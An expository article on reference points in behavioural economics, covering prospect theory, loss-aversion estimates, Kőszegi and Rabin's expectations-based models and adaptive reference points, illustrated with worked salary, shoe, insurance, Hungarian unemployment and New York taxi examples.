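# Reference points that follow expectations, and how fast people adapt to gains and losses

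## How people come to see an outcome as a gain or a loss

A reference point is the level with which a person compares an outcome. The person sees anything above that level as a gain and anything below it as a loss. Economists and psychologists use the idea to explain why people with the same salary or commute can feel differently about it. The reference point also changes, though researchers disagree about how. For example, someone who gets used to a higher salary begins to compare later salaries with that one.

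Suppose an employee earns $4,000 a month, expects a 10% pay rise and gets 5%. She has gained $200 a month compared with her old pay, but she is $200 short of the $4,400 she expected. If she compares her new pay with what she expected, she may well see the rise as a loss. Her old pay is a status quo reference point, meaning what a person has now or had at the start. The $4,400 is an expectations-based reference point, which comes from what she recently believed would happen. The example, without the dollar figures, comes from *Reference dependence*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics.

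### The value function

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this kind of comparison into a theory of choice, which they called prospect theory. Economists had usually assumed that people value their total wealth or consumption. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people value changes, and they described the valuation with a curve, the value function. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later gave the curve a formula. In a slightly simplified version, with x standing for the outcome minus the reference point, it runs:

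- v(x) = x^α when x is zero or a gain
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^α when x is a loss

In the formula, people compare an outcome with a reference point, and x is the distance from that point rather than a total. Losses weigh more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion, and λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. (A person with λ below 1 is gain-seeking, which means the gain weighs more.) An exponent α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so each further dollar matters less the further a person already is from the reference point.

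Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median exponent of 0.88 from the choices of 25 graduate students. With that exponent and, for round numbers, λ = 2, the employee's extra $200 has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106, against her old pay. Against the pay she expected, the same payslip has a value of −2 × 200^0.88, or about −212. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between these values are meaningful. If she gets the full 10% after all, the $400 rise has a value of about 195 against her old pay. Because of diminishing sensitivity, the second $200 adds only 89 to the 106 from the first.

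### How heavily losses weigh

Several estimates support a λ of about 2. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large a gain they would need to accept an even bet. The median answer was roughly double the possible loss: $202 against a loss of $100, and $61 against a loss of $25. Their fitted median for λ was 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

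Other attempts to pool the evidence give lower estimates of loss aversion. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), a paper mostly about language models, lists three results. Brown and colleagues got 1.96, and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues, using only lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses that came in no particular order, and got 1.07, which is almost no loss aversion. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a replication atlas, describes a similar result. Zeif and Yechiam could reproduce an earlier finding of loss aversion in its original set-up. But when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, in five studies with 2,001 people, they found none for small amounts.

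Loss aversion also depends on who is asked. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even bet to win $10 or lose $12. Sixty per cent took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Someone who values such small sums in proportion to their size would take the bet only if 10 is more than 12λ, which means λ is below about 0.83. Economists whom the team polled beforehand guessed the students' figure almost exactly, but also guessed 30% for the general public. Across all their surveys, Chapman and colleagues estimated that around half of US adults are gain-seeking, which they call "loss tolerant". Only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, so a general fondness for gambling does not explain these results. Most earlier studies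 of loss aversion used students, which is a serious problem for the claim that λ = 2 describes everyone.

Whether a gain or a loss feels stronger may also depend on the starting point. In *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, Mellers et al. (2021) asked people to imagine a salary and rate their feelings about it from −5 to +5, then to rate salaries $10,000 higher and $10,000 lower. From a pleasant $60,000, the cut moved average feelings by 3.88 points and the increase by 1.56. From an unpleasant $20,000, the pattern was gain-seeking, with the increase moving feelings by 4.55 points and the cut by 1.49. But when Mellers et al. asked other people directly which change would feel stronger, most picked the loss, whatever the starting salary. The starting point may therefore not fully reconcile the conflicting results, and Mellers et al. have no theory of the direct comparisons.

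So 2 is probably best taken as a fair average of the published estimates, many of them from students in laboratories, rather than as a constant of human nature. The idea of a reference point still applies to a person whose λ is 1. An employee with λ = 1 who was counting on a 10% rise still sees the 5% rise as a $200 shortfall, but it hurts her no more than an unexpected $200 would have pleased her.

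The evidence for diminishing sensitivity is stronger. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found it for both gains and losses. The average estimates correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so the curve bends more than Tversky and Kahneman thought. The estimates vary a great deal between studies, though, and the best single predictor of them was the method researchers used to elicit choices.

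### What the 1979 theory left open

Applying the value function requires knowing the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky usually took this to be the status quo. They also mentioned social norms and aspirations but did not specify how the reference point changes over time, as Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006) observe in *Reference Point Adaptation*.

The status quo works well enough as a reference point in a laboratory, where people arrive, receive some money and make a few choices, but elsewhere it can give odd results. Someone who sells their own bicycle may feel its absence as a loss, but the owner of a bicycle shop surely does not feel a loss at every sale. *Reference dependence*, the source of the bicycle example, lists three other possible reference points: past consumption, goals and recent expectations. Goals can clearly serve as reference points. If two women each manage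 35 sit-ups before they tire, the one who was aiming for 31 is pleased and the one who was aiming for 39 is not. Investors seem to have another reference point as well. Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues found that the highest price a stock has reached affects decisions to sell it, but only if the investor owned the stock at the time. Theorists are still working on what determines the reference point. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), it is the solution to a maximisation problem, and λ is derived as the ratio of the loss curve's slope to the gain curve's slope at that point.

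A person's reference point can affect what they do. Arkes and colleagues describe an investor who buys a stock at $30 and watches it drop to $20. She expects it to rise or fall by $5 next, with equal chances. If her reference point is still $30, both possible prices leave her with a loss. Because of diminishing sensitivity, getting $5 back would relieve her more than losing another $5 would hurt, so the gamble is attractive and she tends to hold. If her reference point has come down to $20, she faces an equal chance of gaining or losing $5. Loss aversion makes that bet unattractive, so she tends to sell.

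The table gives the numbers for her choice, again using an exponent of 0.88 and λ = 2, with a weight of one half on each of the two possible prices.

| Her reference point | Value of selling at $20 | Value of holding | She tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | −15.2 | −15.0 | hold |
| $25 | −8.2 | −7.6 | hold |
| $20 | 0 | −2.1 | sell |

The advantage of holding at a reference point of $30 is small, 0.2 compared with an advantage of 2.1 for selling at a reference point of $20. It comes entirely from the bend in the curve, since λ multiplies both options equally and doesn't affect which is better. At $20, the advantage of selling comes entirely from λ. A gain-seeking investor would therefore keep holding even after she had fully adapted to the new price, so given what Chapman and colleagues found, the textbook prediction may fail for many people. An investor who has adapted halfway (the middle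 row) also still holds, and on these numbers she switches to selling only once her reference point has fallen to about $23.

### Strength of feeling, amount of adaptation and speed

Adaptation is the movement of the reference point towards the level a person actually experiences. Writers on the subject can easily confuse how strongly a person feels a loss, how far the reference point has moved, and how fast it moves.

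Suppose Anna and Ben each bought the stock at $30 and still own it at $20. Anna's reference point drops to $26 within a day and stays there. Ben's stays at $30 for a month, then falls to $20 over the following year. Anna adapted sooner, but Ben adapted more, so in the end only Anna still sees a loss, of $6. How soon and how much they adapted doesn't determine λ for either of them. Their friend Carla, who has a very low λ, may look calm on the first day even though her reference point hasn't moved.

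Someone who meets the three of them once and finds one upset and two calm cannot tell who has adapted. To measure how much a person has adapted, a researcher has to locate the person's reference point before and after the change. Measuring speed requires locating it on several dates, or at least knowing how long it took to move.

Published work does not always separate how far a reference point moves from how fast it moves. Arkes and colleagues asked students what price a stock would need to reach today to make them as happy as an earlier rise had, and used the answers to calculate how far the reference point had moved. They found more movement after gains than after losses, but in the same abstract they describe the adaptation to gains as "faster". Their calculation also assumes that the value function keeps its shape from one month to the next. If the same gain now pleased a student less,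 that student would need a higher price to feel as happy again, and the calculation would count this as a shift in the reference point even if there had been none.

There are three main views of how the reference point moves. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin tie it to what people recently expected. A second view is that it follows experience with a delay, and a third is that it rises after gains more readily than it falls after losses. The views are usually hard to tell apart because people mostly expect what they are used to. An employee who has earned $4,000 for years and expects to go on earning it has the same reference point under all three. Researchers can better distinguish them when people expect something different from what they are used to, or when it is possible to compare how people adapt to a gain and a loss of the same size. Such cases can help show whether a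 change in expectations alone alters what people do, and whether people adapt differently to gains and losses outside stock trading. The answers also bear on artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether people quickly take its conveniences for granted, and whether they go on feeling reduced human control (less ability to make, check and reverse decisions themselves, alone or through institutions) as a loss or come to treat it as normal.

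## The view that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people's reference point is what they recently expected, and that the status quo matters only because people so often expect it to continue. In most of the experiments that seem to show people using the status quo as a reference point, the participants had every reason to expect it to last. Someone who receives a mug in a laboratory, for example, probably expects to take it home. If she then asks a high price for it, her reference point may be what she owned or what she expected to keep, and both include the mug.

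Their examples are most persuasive when they involve things people don't own. A person who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never thought of going. A patient who has been dreading a painful dental procedure is relieved to learn that she doesn't need it, and her relief is hard to explain as a change in what she owns. People consume meals, travel and entertainment rather than keep them, so they have no possession to serve as a status quo reference point. Expectations also explain the case of the bicycle-shop owner, who expects to sell her stock and so is more likely to feel a loss if a sale she was counting on falls through.

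*Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) traces the idea to David Bell in 1985 and to Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in 1986, who proposed that people feel elated or disappointed when a gamble turns out better or worse than its average. Kőszegi and Rabin added a rule for working out what a person expects in any situation, including what she expects herself to do.

### Consumption utility plus gain–loss utility

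In the 1979 version of prospect theory, only gains and losses have value. But someone who unexpectedly receives $100 enjoys what she buys with it as well as the surprise. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore add two terms together:

u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r)

Here c is the outcome and r is the reference point. Consumption utility, m(c), is the value the outcome has in itself. Gain–loss utility, n(c|r), is the extra pleasure or displeasure from comparing the outcome with the reference point.

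Most outcomes have several parts, or dimensions. A purchase, for example, changes both what the buyer has and how much money is left. In the model, a person makes a separate comparison in each dimension and the results add up:

n(c|r) = μ(m₁(c₁) − m₁(r₁)) + μ(m₂(c₂) − m₂(r₂)) + …

The subscripts number the dimensions. The function μ does the job of the old value function, except that it applies to differences in consumption utility. This is why people mind losing a $10 bill more than they mind losing a paper clip. Kőszegi and Rabin often use a simple version of μ that leaves out diminishing sensitivity:

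- μ(x) = ηx when x is zero or a gain
- μ(x) = ηλx when x is a loss

The symbol η is the weight of gain–loss utility relative to consumption utility. If η = 0, a person doesn't care about comparisons.

The λ in this formula multiplies only losses in gain–loss utility, whereas the λ that most experimenters estimate is the overall ratio of losses to gains. If η = 1 and λ = 2, unexpectedly gaining something worth $10 adds 10 in consumption utility and 10 in gain–loss utility, or 20 in all. Unexpectedly losing it subtracts 10 in consumption utility and 20 in gain–loss utility, or 30 in all. The loss therefore counts only 1.5 times as much as the gain. With η still at 1, λ would have to be 3 to produce the two-to-one ratio typical of published estimates.

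In the model, people compare each dimension separately. A shopper who pays $50 for shoes worth $60 to her can feel a gain of shoes and a loss of money at the same time, and the loss weighs more. If she netted everything out, she would just gain $10. The choice of dimensions therefore matters a good deal, and physical goods are not always the right ones. Kőszegi and Rabin mention two brands of orange juice that a drinker can barely tell apart. If each brand were its own dimension, she might refuse to swap six ounces of one for eight ounces of the other, which is absurd. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a working paper that came before the article, Kőszegi and Rabin (2004) suggest using kinds of experience instead. A diner expecting one of twenty Chinese dishes feels no loss whichever she eats, some loss if dinner turns out to be Italian, and a bigger loss if she ends up at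 the cinema with no dinner. This is sensible, but researchers then have to judge which experiences people treat as alike.

### When the expectation is itself uncertain

People often don't know what will happen, so the reference point can be a whole probability distribution. The person compares what she gets with everything she thought she might get, and gives each comparison the probability she had attached to it. If F is the distribution of outcomes and G is the distribution she expected, her utility is:

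U(F|G) = ∫∫ u(c|r) dG(r) dF(c)

In words, this is the average of u(c|r) over all the outcomes she could get and all the reference points she held.

Suppose someone expects an even chance of $0 or $100 and then gets $50. She has gained $50 compared with $0 and lost $50 compared with $100. With η = 1 and λ = 2, losses count double, so her gain–loss utility is half of 50 minus half of 100, or −25. Her disappointment at missing the $100 outweighs her relief at avoiding the $0. In the models of Bell and of Loomes and Sugden, she compares the $50 with the average, which is also $50, and feels neither gain nor loss.

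Kőszegi and Rabin said in 2006 that they knew of no evidence on whether the disappointment or the relief is stronger in such cases. They cited an experiment by Jeff Larsen and colleagues in which people who won $5 when they might have won $9 reported both good and bad feelings. That supports the idea that people make several comparisons at once, but it doesn't show which one is strongest.

### Plans that people will keep to

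A person's expectations are hard to work out because what happens to her depends partly on what she does, and what she wants to do depends on what she expected. Kőszegi and Rabin deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that she knows the true probabilities of whatever she cannot control and correctly predicts her own behaviour. She therefore can't expect to do something she would back out of when the time came.

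This leads to the idea of a personal equilibrium, a plan that a person will want to follow if she expects to follow it. F is a personal equilibrium if U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F) for every alternative F′ open to her. The reference point on both sides is F because changing her mind at the last minute doesn't change what she had expected.

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with a woman shopping for shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her, the price is p, η = 1 and λ = 2.

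If she expects to buy the shoes and does, nothing surprises her, and her utility is 60 − p. If she leaves without them, she keeps the p dollars she expected to spend, which is a gain of p. But she also loses shoes she expected to own, which lowers her utility by 2 × 60 = 120. She will buy as long as 60 − p is at least p − 120, which is true at any price up to $90.

If she expects not to buy, walking out gives her zero. Buying gives her 60 − p in consumption utility, plus a gain of 60 for the unexpected shoes, minus a loss of 2p for the unexpected expense. The total is 120 − 3p, so she refuses to buy at any price above $40.

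Between $40 and $90, her choice depends on what she expected. At $75, she will buy the shoes if she came to buy them but not if she only came to look, even with the same tastes and the same amount of money. Both buying and not buying are personal equilibria at that price.

If a person can choose among several plans that she knows she would keep to, she will presumably choose the one she likes best. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the preferred personal equilibrium, the personal equilibrium with the highest U(F|F). For the shopper, planning to buy and buying is worth 60 − p, while planning not to buy and not buying is worth zero. So if she knows the price in advance and chooses the better plan, she buys at any price up to $60 and no higher, just as she would if she had no gain–loss utility. The wider range from $40 to $90 applies to someone who has come to expect to buy or not to buy without choosing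 her plan this way.

The results differ when the shopper is uncertain about the price. In the table, she has formed a firm expectation and then finds a price she hadn't thought likely.

| What she expected | Highest price she will pay |
|---|---|
| Not to buy | $40 |
| An even chance of free shoes, otherwise a price too high to pay | $50 |
| To get the shoes free | $60 |
| To buy them for $15 | $65 |
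| To buy them for $30 | $70 |
| To buy them at exactly the price she finds | $90 |

In the first three rows she never expects to spend anything, but she is more and more confident of getting the shoes. The more confident she is, the more it would hurt to go without, so she will pay more. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect. From the third row down, she is sure of getting the shoes and only the price she expects changes. A price of $65 feels worse to someone who expected to pay $15 than to someone who expected to pay $30. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the comparison effect, and it means that a shop can lower what people are willing to pay by leading them to expect a bargain. Some car dealers rely on the attachment effect when they promise a very low price and then try to raise it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. This can backfire if the new price seems too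 high compared with the old one.

Having the chance to buy can even make the shopper worse off. Suppose the shoes are equally likely to be free or to cost $30. She knows she will take them if they are free, and this expectation makes her attached enough to pay the $30 if she has to. She then feels the $30 as a loss compared with paying nothing. If λ is above 7, the expected pain outweighs the value of the shoes, and she would be better off if the shop were closed. However, no average estimate of loss aversion is close to 7, and at λ = 2 the outing is still worth 37.5 to her.

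### Decisions made long in advance

The shopper makes her final decision just before she gets the shoes, when it is too late to change what she expected. But people make some decisions long before the outcome. Someone who signs an insurance contract in January has had time to get used to it if something goes wrong in June. Kőszegi and Rabin define a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium for such cases in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, their 2007 paper on gambling and insurance. This is the option F for which U(F|F) is at least as large as U(F′|F′) for every alternative F′. The reference point changes with the choice because the person will have come to expect whatever she picks.

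In their example, a person has an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it. They set the premium at $55, but asking the most she would pay is more useful, again assuming η = 1, λ = 2 and no diminishing sensitivity.

If she expects to stay uninsured and does, her utility is −75. She pays $50 on average, and comparing the two possible results with each other lowers her utility by another 25. If she commits to insurance in advance, she expects to pay the premium, so it lowers her utility only by its face value. She will therefore commit at any premium up to $75.

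Now suppose she can drop the insurance at the last minute, and the premium is $70. If she expected to pay it, going without insurance offers a possible gain of $70 and a possible loss of $30. Her utility from taking the risk is then −45, which is higher than the −70 from paying, so she backs out. But a person with rational expectations knows that she would back out, so she can't expect to be insured. She is left with the risk and a utility of −75, which is worse than if she had paid the $70. Insurance that she can drop is worth buying only if the premium is $60 or less.

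The same person is therefore willing to pay $75 or $60 depending on when her decision becomes final. This may help explain why people pay so much for extended warranties and low deductibles. It also makes the model harder to apply, because the researcher has to know which of the two situations a person is in.

Choice-acclimating equilibrium also has a less believable implication. Someone with η = 1 and λ = 2 who is offered a free 10% chance of $100 values it at only $1, because it comes with a 90% chance of disappointment. At λ = 3, the value is −$8, and she turns the free chance down, yet few people refuse free raffle tickets. Kőszegi and Rabin defend the general idea by arguing that a prisoner may be worse off with a slight hope of release, because the hope makes staying in prison harder to bear. They also cite experiments by Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu in which people valued a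 gamble at less than its worst possible result. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people may not realise how much hoping for a prize will add to the disappointment of missing it. This is plausible, but it would mean that people predict their own reactions less well than the model assumes.

### Why a foreseen change brings no gain or loss

Suppose an employee who earns $4,000 a month has known for a year that her pay will fall to $3,600 in July. When July comes, her reference point and her pay are both $3,600. The difference is zero, and μ(0) = 0, so she feels no loss. A colleague who hears about the cut on payday has a reference point of $4,000. He feels a loss of 2 × 400 = 800 on top of having less to spend.

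Similarly, someone who was certain of a 10% pay rise and gets it has more money, but no gain–loss utility from it. If everything is certain and she chooses the plan she likes best, she behaves as if gains and losses didn't matter, as the shopper did when she knew the price. People don't usually feel their regular spending as a series of losses because they expect it, as when they have budgeted for the rent.

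On this view, people still mind a change they foresaw. The employee is $400 a month poorer, and her consumption utility is lower for as long as the cut lasts. Only the extra pain of falling short of her expectations disappears. If the cut takes away something she badly needs, the drop in consumption utility may be most of the harm even when the cut is a surprise.

The change also has to be fully foreseen. If she thought there was an even chance of the cut, she feels half of her colleague's loss if it happens, or −400. If her pay stays at $4,000, she feels a gain of 200. The average is −100, so counting only gains and losses, the uncertainty is worse for her than knowing that her pay will fall.

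The result follows directly from the assumption that people's beliefs set their reference point, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. If people instead compare their pay with what they are used to, the employee will feel a loss in July however much warning she had.

### Good and bad news

There is something odd about an employee who learns that her pay will fall and feels nothing until July, and then nothing in July either. In the 2006 model, people feel gains and losses only when they consume something. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, changed this by letting people react to the news itself. In each period t, utility is:

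uₜ = m(cₜ) + Σ γ(t,τ) × n(Fₜ(τ) | Fₜ₋₁(τ))

The sum runs over every period τ from the present onward. Fₜ(τ) is what the person now believes about her consumption in period τ, and Fₜ₋₁(τ) is what she believed one period ago. She feels good news as a gain and bad news as a loss, and losses still weigh more. The weight γ(t,τ) is 1 for present consumption. For later consumption it is normally smaller, and it grows as the date gets closer.

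Suppose that news a year ahead has a weight of 0.3, and count only July's pay, which the employee plans to spend in July. On the day she hears about the cut, she feels a loss of 0.3 × 800 = 240. In July she feels no further loss. Her colleague feels the full loss of 800 on payday. Early warning makes the loss earlier and smaller, but doesn't remove it. Only someone who had always expected the lower pay would feel no loss.

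The 2009 paper also changes how people compare their new and old beliefs. They match the worst outcomes they now think possible with the worst they thought possible before, the next worst with the next worst, and so on up to the best. Someone who expected either 0 or 100 minutes with the actor Johnny Depp, and now expects either 20 or 120, has gained 20 minutes. If she now expects either 20 or 80, she has gained 20 minutes at the bottom and lost 20 at the top. An advantage of this method is that she feels no gain or loss if her beliefs haven't changed. Under the 2006 formula, which compares every new possibility with every old one, she would feel a loss even on a day without news.

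This view implies that people should like to hear news early and all at once. Suppose someone thinks she has an even chance of getting a job and can listen to a rumour before the decision comes out. If the rumour is right with probability q, she wants to hear it only if γ is less than 2(q − ½). For a rumour that is right 75% of the time, γ has to be below 0.5. A favourable rumour raises her hopes, and if it turns out to be wrong, her disappointment is larger than the pleasure it gave her. She would welcome a completely reliable early answer at any γ below 1.

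Some evidence suggests that people dislike getting information in pieces. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, people bet much less on a favourable lottery when they saw the result of every round than when they saw the combined result of three rounds. But taken literally, the model implies that a constant stream of tiny news items would be unbearable, yet many people check their investments every day or follow a match minute by minute. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this prediction is unrealistic and blame it mainly on the assumption that people switch completely to their new beliefs from one period to the next, which makes little sense when the periods are very short.

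The news model also implies that people respond differently to good and bad surprises about money. When γ is below 1, a person spends a small windfall straight away, because a gain now feels better than the prospect of a gain later. After a small loss, she keeps her present spending as it was and plans to cut back later. Kőszegi and Rabin point to John Shea's finding of this kind of asymmetry among unionised employees. In this model, a household can raise its spending quickly after good news and lower it slowly after bad news even though its reference point moves equally fast in both directions, because it is choosing when to feel the surprise. This spending pattern is therefore not enough to show that a reference point rises faster than it falls.

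The size of γ is mostly guesswork. Kőszegi and Rabin knew of almost no evidence on how the effect of news depends on distance in time. They suspected that bad news about tomorrow hurts considerably less than bad news about today, but that bad news about a day 117 days away hurts about as much as bad news about a day 116 days away.

### How recent is recent?

In 2006 Kőszegi and Rabin defined the reference point as a person's recent beliefs, those she held between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome. The reference point must be slightly out of date to explain why news can still hurt after she has accepted it. If she learns that she won't be getting $100 she had long expected, she believes it at once, but five minutes later she will still feel that she has lost $100. Kőszegi and Rabin gave no rule for identifying when she first focused on the decision, and they didn't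 specify how long "shortly before" is.

This can reverse the prediction. Suppose the shoes cost $65. One shopper has been thinking about them for weeks and felt sure they would cost $30. According to the table, she will pay up to $70, so she buys them. Another shopper, with the same tastes, first thinks of buying when she sees the shoes and their price in the window. She has no earlier expectation to count, and her preferred plan is to buy only at $60 or less, so she doesn't buy them. To explain the difference, a researcher has to know what each shopper expected beforehand and when she started thinking about the purchase.

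In 2007, Kőszegi and Rabin listed the unspecified lag among the weaknesses of their theory. In 2009, they wrote that perhaps its greatest weakness is that it takes as given which decisions and risks a person is focusing on, and that this may make some of its predictions hard to test.

One objection is that a model with this much freedom can fit almost anything. A researcher can explain the $65 purchase by saying that the shopper formed her expectation weeks ago, or explain a decision not to buy by saying that she formed it at the window. The researcher can also choose between preferred and choice-acclimating equilibrium, which gave premiums of $60 and $75 for the same insurance. O'Donoghue and Sprenger write of the "potential slipperiness" of having several solution methods. They complain that researchers have often paid too little attention to which method fits the situation, and that they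 most often use the choice-acclimating version because it is easier to work with, sometimes where it doesn't belong.

Kőszegi and Rabin answer that the alternative was worse, because before their model a researcher could choose almost any reference point that seemed to suit the case. O'Donoghue and Sprenger list some of those in use, including a person's earlier wealth, a mug, a daily earnings target, par on a golf hole and the price someone paid for a house or a share. Even "the status quo" can mean several things. An employee whose salary falls is still adding to her wealth every month, so a researcher can count the cut as a loss only by treating the usual monthly increase in wealth as the status quo. To explain why a small pay rise disappoints her, the researcher has to change the definition again. If the reference point is what she rationally expected, one rule covers both cases, and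 the researcher can work out her expectations from the facts of her situation.

New York taxi drivers provide a good test of this reply. Some researchers thought that drivers go home once they reach a daily income target. Henry Farber found that a target could best explain the data only if it varied from driver to driver and from day to day, and concluded that the idea wasn't much use. But if the target is what the driver expects to earn, it should vary. A driver who usually makes $200 has a target of about $200 on a normal day, more on a busy holiday and zero on a day off. An unexpectedly good morning may then lead a driver to stop early, but a good morning the driver expected gives no such reason to stop. Researchers can estimate those expectations from average earnings, without choosing a target to suit the results.

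The reply is convincing about what people expect, but much less so about when they came to expect it. Assuming rational expectations doesn't help a researcher decide whether the shopper's beliefs from last month or from this morning matter. It is also a strong assumption. Kőszegi and Rabin mention evidence that people underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change, which means that people don't fully understand how their own reference points move. A researcher can get round some of this by telling people in a laboratory exactly what to expect and when. Outside the laboratory, the 2009 model's predictions depend heavily on how long a "period" is, because a person's new beliefs become her whole reference point one period later. The researcher has to decide whether a period is a minute or a year, and the model doesn't allow for a reference point that moves only part of the way each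 month.

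## The view that the comparison point trails behind experience

An employee who gets a raise may at first compare her new pay with her old pay, then with an amount in between, and only after some months with the new pay itself. On this view, her reference point is a slow-moving average of her past pay. In 1999, seven years before Rabin's model with Kőszegi, David Bowman, Deborah Minehart and Matthew Rabin proposed an early version in which people compare what they consume with what they consumed before. Later researchers have averaged past income or past expectations instead, and have tried to measure how far back the average reaches.

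### Job seekers in Hungary

In *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2016) assumed that unemployed people compare what they can now spend with their average income over recent months. Someone who has just lost her job feels a large shortfall and searches hard for work. As months of low income enter the average, the shortfall shrinks and she searches less, until her benefits are about to drop.

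A Hungarian reform in November 2005 allowed a test of this. Before the reform, Hungary paid a constant unemployment benefit for 270 days and then a lower payment called unemployment assistance. After it, the benefit was higher for the first 90 days and lower for the next 180. The total over the 270 days stayed about the same, and the later assistance hardly changed. Someone still out of work on day 271 therefore faced the same future under both systems. If only the future mattered, she should have been equally likely to find a job under either.

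Suppose, for illustration, that the old system pays 60 a day for 270 days, the new one pays 80 and then 50, and both then drop to 30. If people compare their income with its average over the past six months, someone under the old system is 30 short on day 271, while someone under the new system is 20 short. Three months later they are 15 and 10 short, and after six months neither feels any loss. A trailing reference point therefore predicts that people under the old system will search harder just after the drop, but that the difference will fade.

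This is roughly what happened. In the weeks before day 270, people under the old system began to find work at a higher rate than people under the new one, and the difference lasted for a couple of months afterwards. The average that best fitted the data covered about the previous six months. DellaVigna and colleagues also tried a reference point fixed at the person's old wage and one based on expectations, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, but neither fitted.

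The model works only if people are very impatient, because patient people would save up for the drop in benefits. In the simplest version, people value money a year away at 8% of its value today, which is hard to believe. When DellaVigna and colleagues let people put extra weight on the present, the figure was a more reasonable 52%. A rival model without reference points, in which people differ in how strongly they respond to incentives, fitted the Hungarian data better. But it implied that people on welfare would stop looking for work if their payments rose by 10%, and it did worst at predicting behaviour in two other data sets. DellaVigna and colleagues couldn't estimate a model in which people gradually learn that jobs are harder to find than they thought, and such learning might explain part of the pattern.

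The Hungarian records show when people left unemployment but not how hard they searched. In *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers*, DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues asked 6,349 people on benefits in Germany about their search effort twice a week for four months. Effort was flat at first, rose as the end of benefits approached and fell afterwards. The fall is consistent with a trailing reference point, but also with a model in which searching becomes harder or easier the longer someone is out of work.

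### A rule for partial adjustment

A six-month average counts every month equally and then drops it completely. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used a rule in which the past fades gradually:

new reference point = θ × old reference point + (1 − θ) × updated expectation

The symbol θ stands for stickiness, the share of the old reference point that a person keeps each period. She adapts instantly if θ is 0 and never adapts if θ is 1.

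Suppose a taxi driver expects to earn $260 in a shift. Soon after he starts, an unusually good fare brings in $50 more than he expected, and nothing else surprises him all day. His updated expectation is $310. The table uses θ = 0.6 per hour, which is close to what Thakral and Tô found.

| Hours after the surprise | Calculation | Reference point | Part of the $50 not yet absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
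| 1 | 0.6 × 260 + 0.4 × 310 | $280.00 | $30.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 × 280 + 0.4 × 310 | $292.00 | $18.00 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 292 + 0.4 × 310 | $299.20 | $10.80 |
| 4 | 0.6 × 299.20 + 0.4 × 310 | $303.52 | $6.48 |

Each hour his reference point moves 40% of the remaining distance to $310, so after four hours it has covered 87% of the gap from $260. With θ = 0 it would jump to $310 at once, and with θ = 1 it would stay at $260 all day.

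The value of θ depends on the length of a period. Thakral and Tô count each trip as a period and estimate θ at 0.84. Because drivers make two or three trips an hour, this describes about the same speed of adjustment as an hourly θ of 0.6. Estimates of θ from different studies are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same length of time.

In this rule, the reference point moves towards what the person now expects, whereas in the Hungarian model it moves towards what she has received. The difference matters for changes that people see coming. The employee, for example, has known for a year that her pay will fall from $4,000 to $3,600 in July. If she compares her pay with her average income over the past six months, she is $400 short in July and $333 short in August, and the shortfall lasts until the end of the year. If her reference point trails behind her expectations, with θ = 0.6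 for each month, she has had twelve months to adjust and is less than a dollar short by July. The expectations-based version is much closer to Kőszegi and Rabin's model, and Thakral and Tô describe their rule as an extension of it.

### When taxi drivers stop work

Taxi drivers are useful for measuring this because they can mostly choose when to go home and New York keeps a record of every fare. Thakral and Tô used the records for 2013, which cover about 173 million trips by 41,000 drivers. At the end of each trip, a driver either stops for the day or looks for another passenger. Thakral and Tô estimated how this choice depended on the driver's earnings in each earlier hour of the shift, allowing for the driver's habits, the hours worked, the time, the neighbourhood and the weather.

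After eight and a half hours, a driver who has just dropped off a passenger has a 13.2% chance of stopping. An extra $26, or 10% of his earnings so far, raises that chance by an amount that depends on when he earned it:

| When he earned the extra $26 | Relative increase in his chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| Hours 1 to 4 | about 1% or less, and not clearly different from zero |
| Hour 5 | 3.6% |
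| Hour 6 | 4.9% |
| Hour 7 | 7.9% |
| Hour 8 | 10.2% |

If a driver worked towards a fixed daily target, it wouldn't matter when he earned his money, because $26 would bring him closer to the target by the same amount at any time of day. If his reference point adjusted instantly, unexpected earnings would bring him no closer to it. Partial adjustment explains why recent earnings matter most. In the worked example, a $50 surprise from four hours ago leaves the driver about $6 closer to his reference point, while one from an hour ago leaves him $30 closer. Once he passes the reference point, extra money is worth less to him, so going home becomes more attractive. Thakral and Tô estimate that a dollar below the reference point counts 2.6 times as much as a dollar above it.

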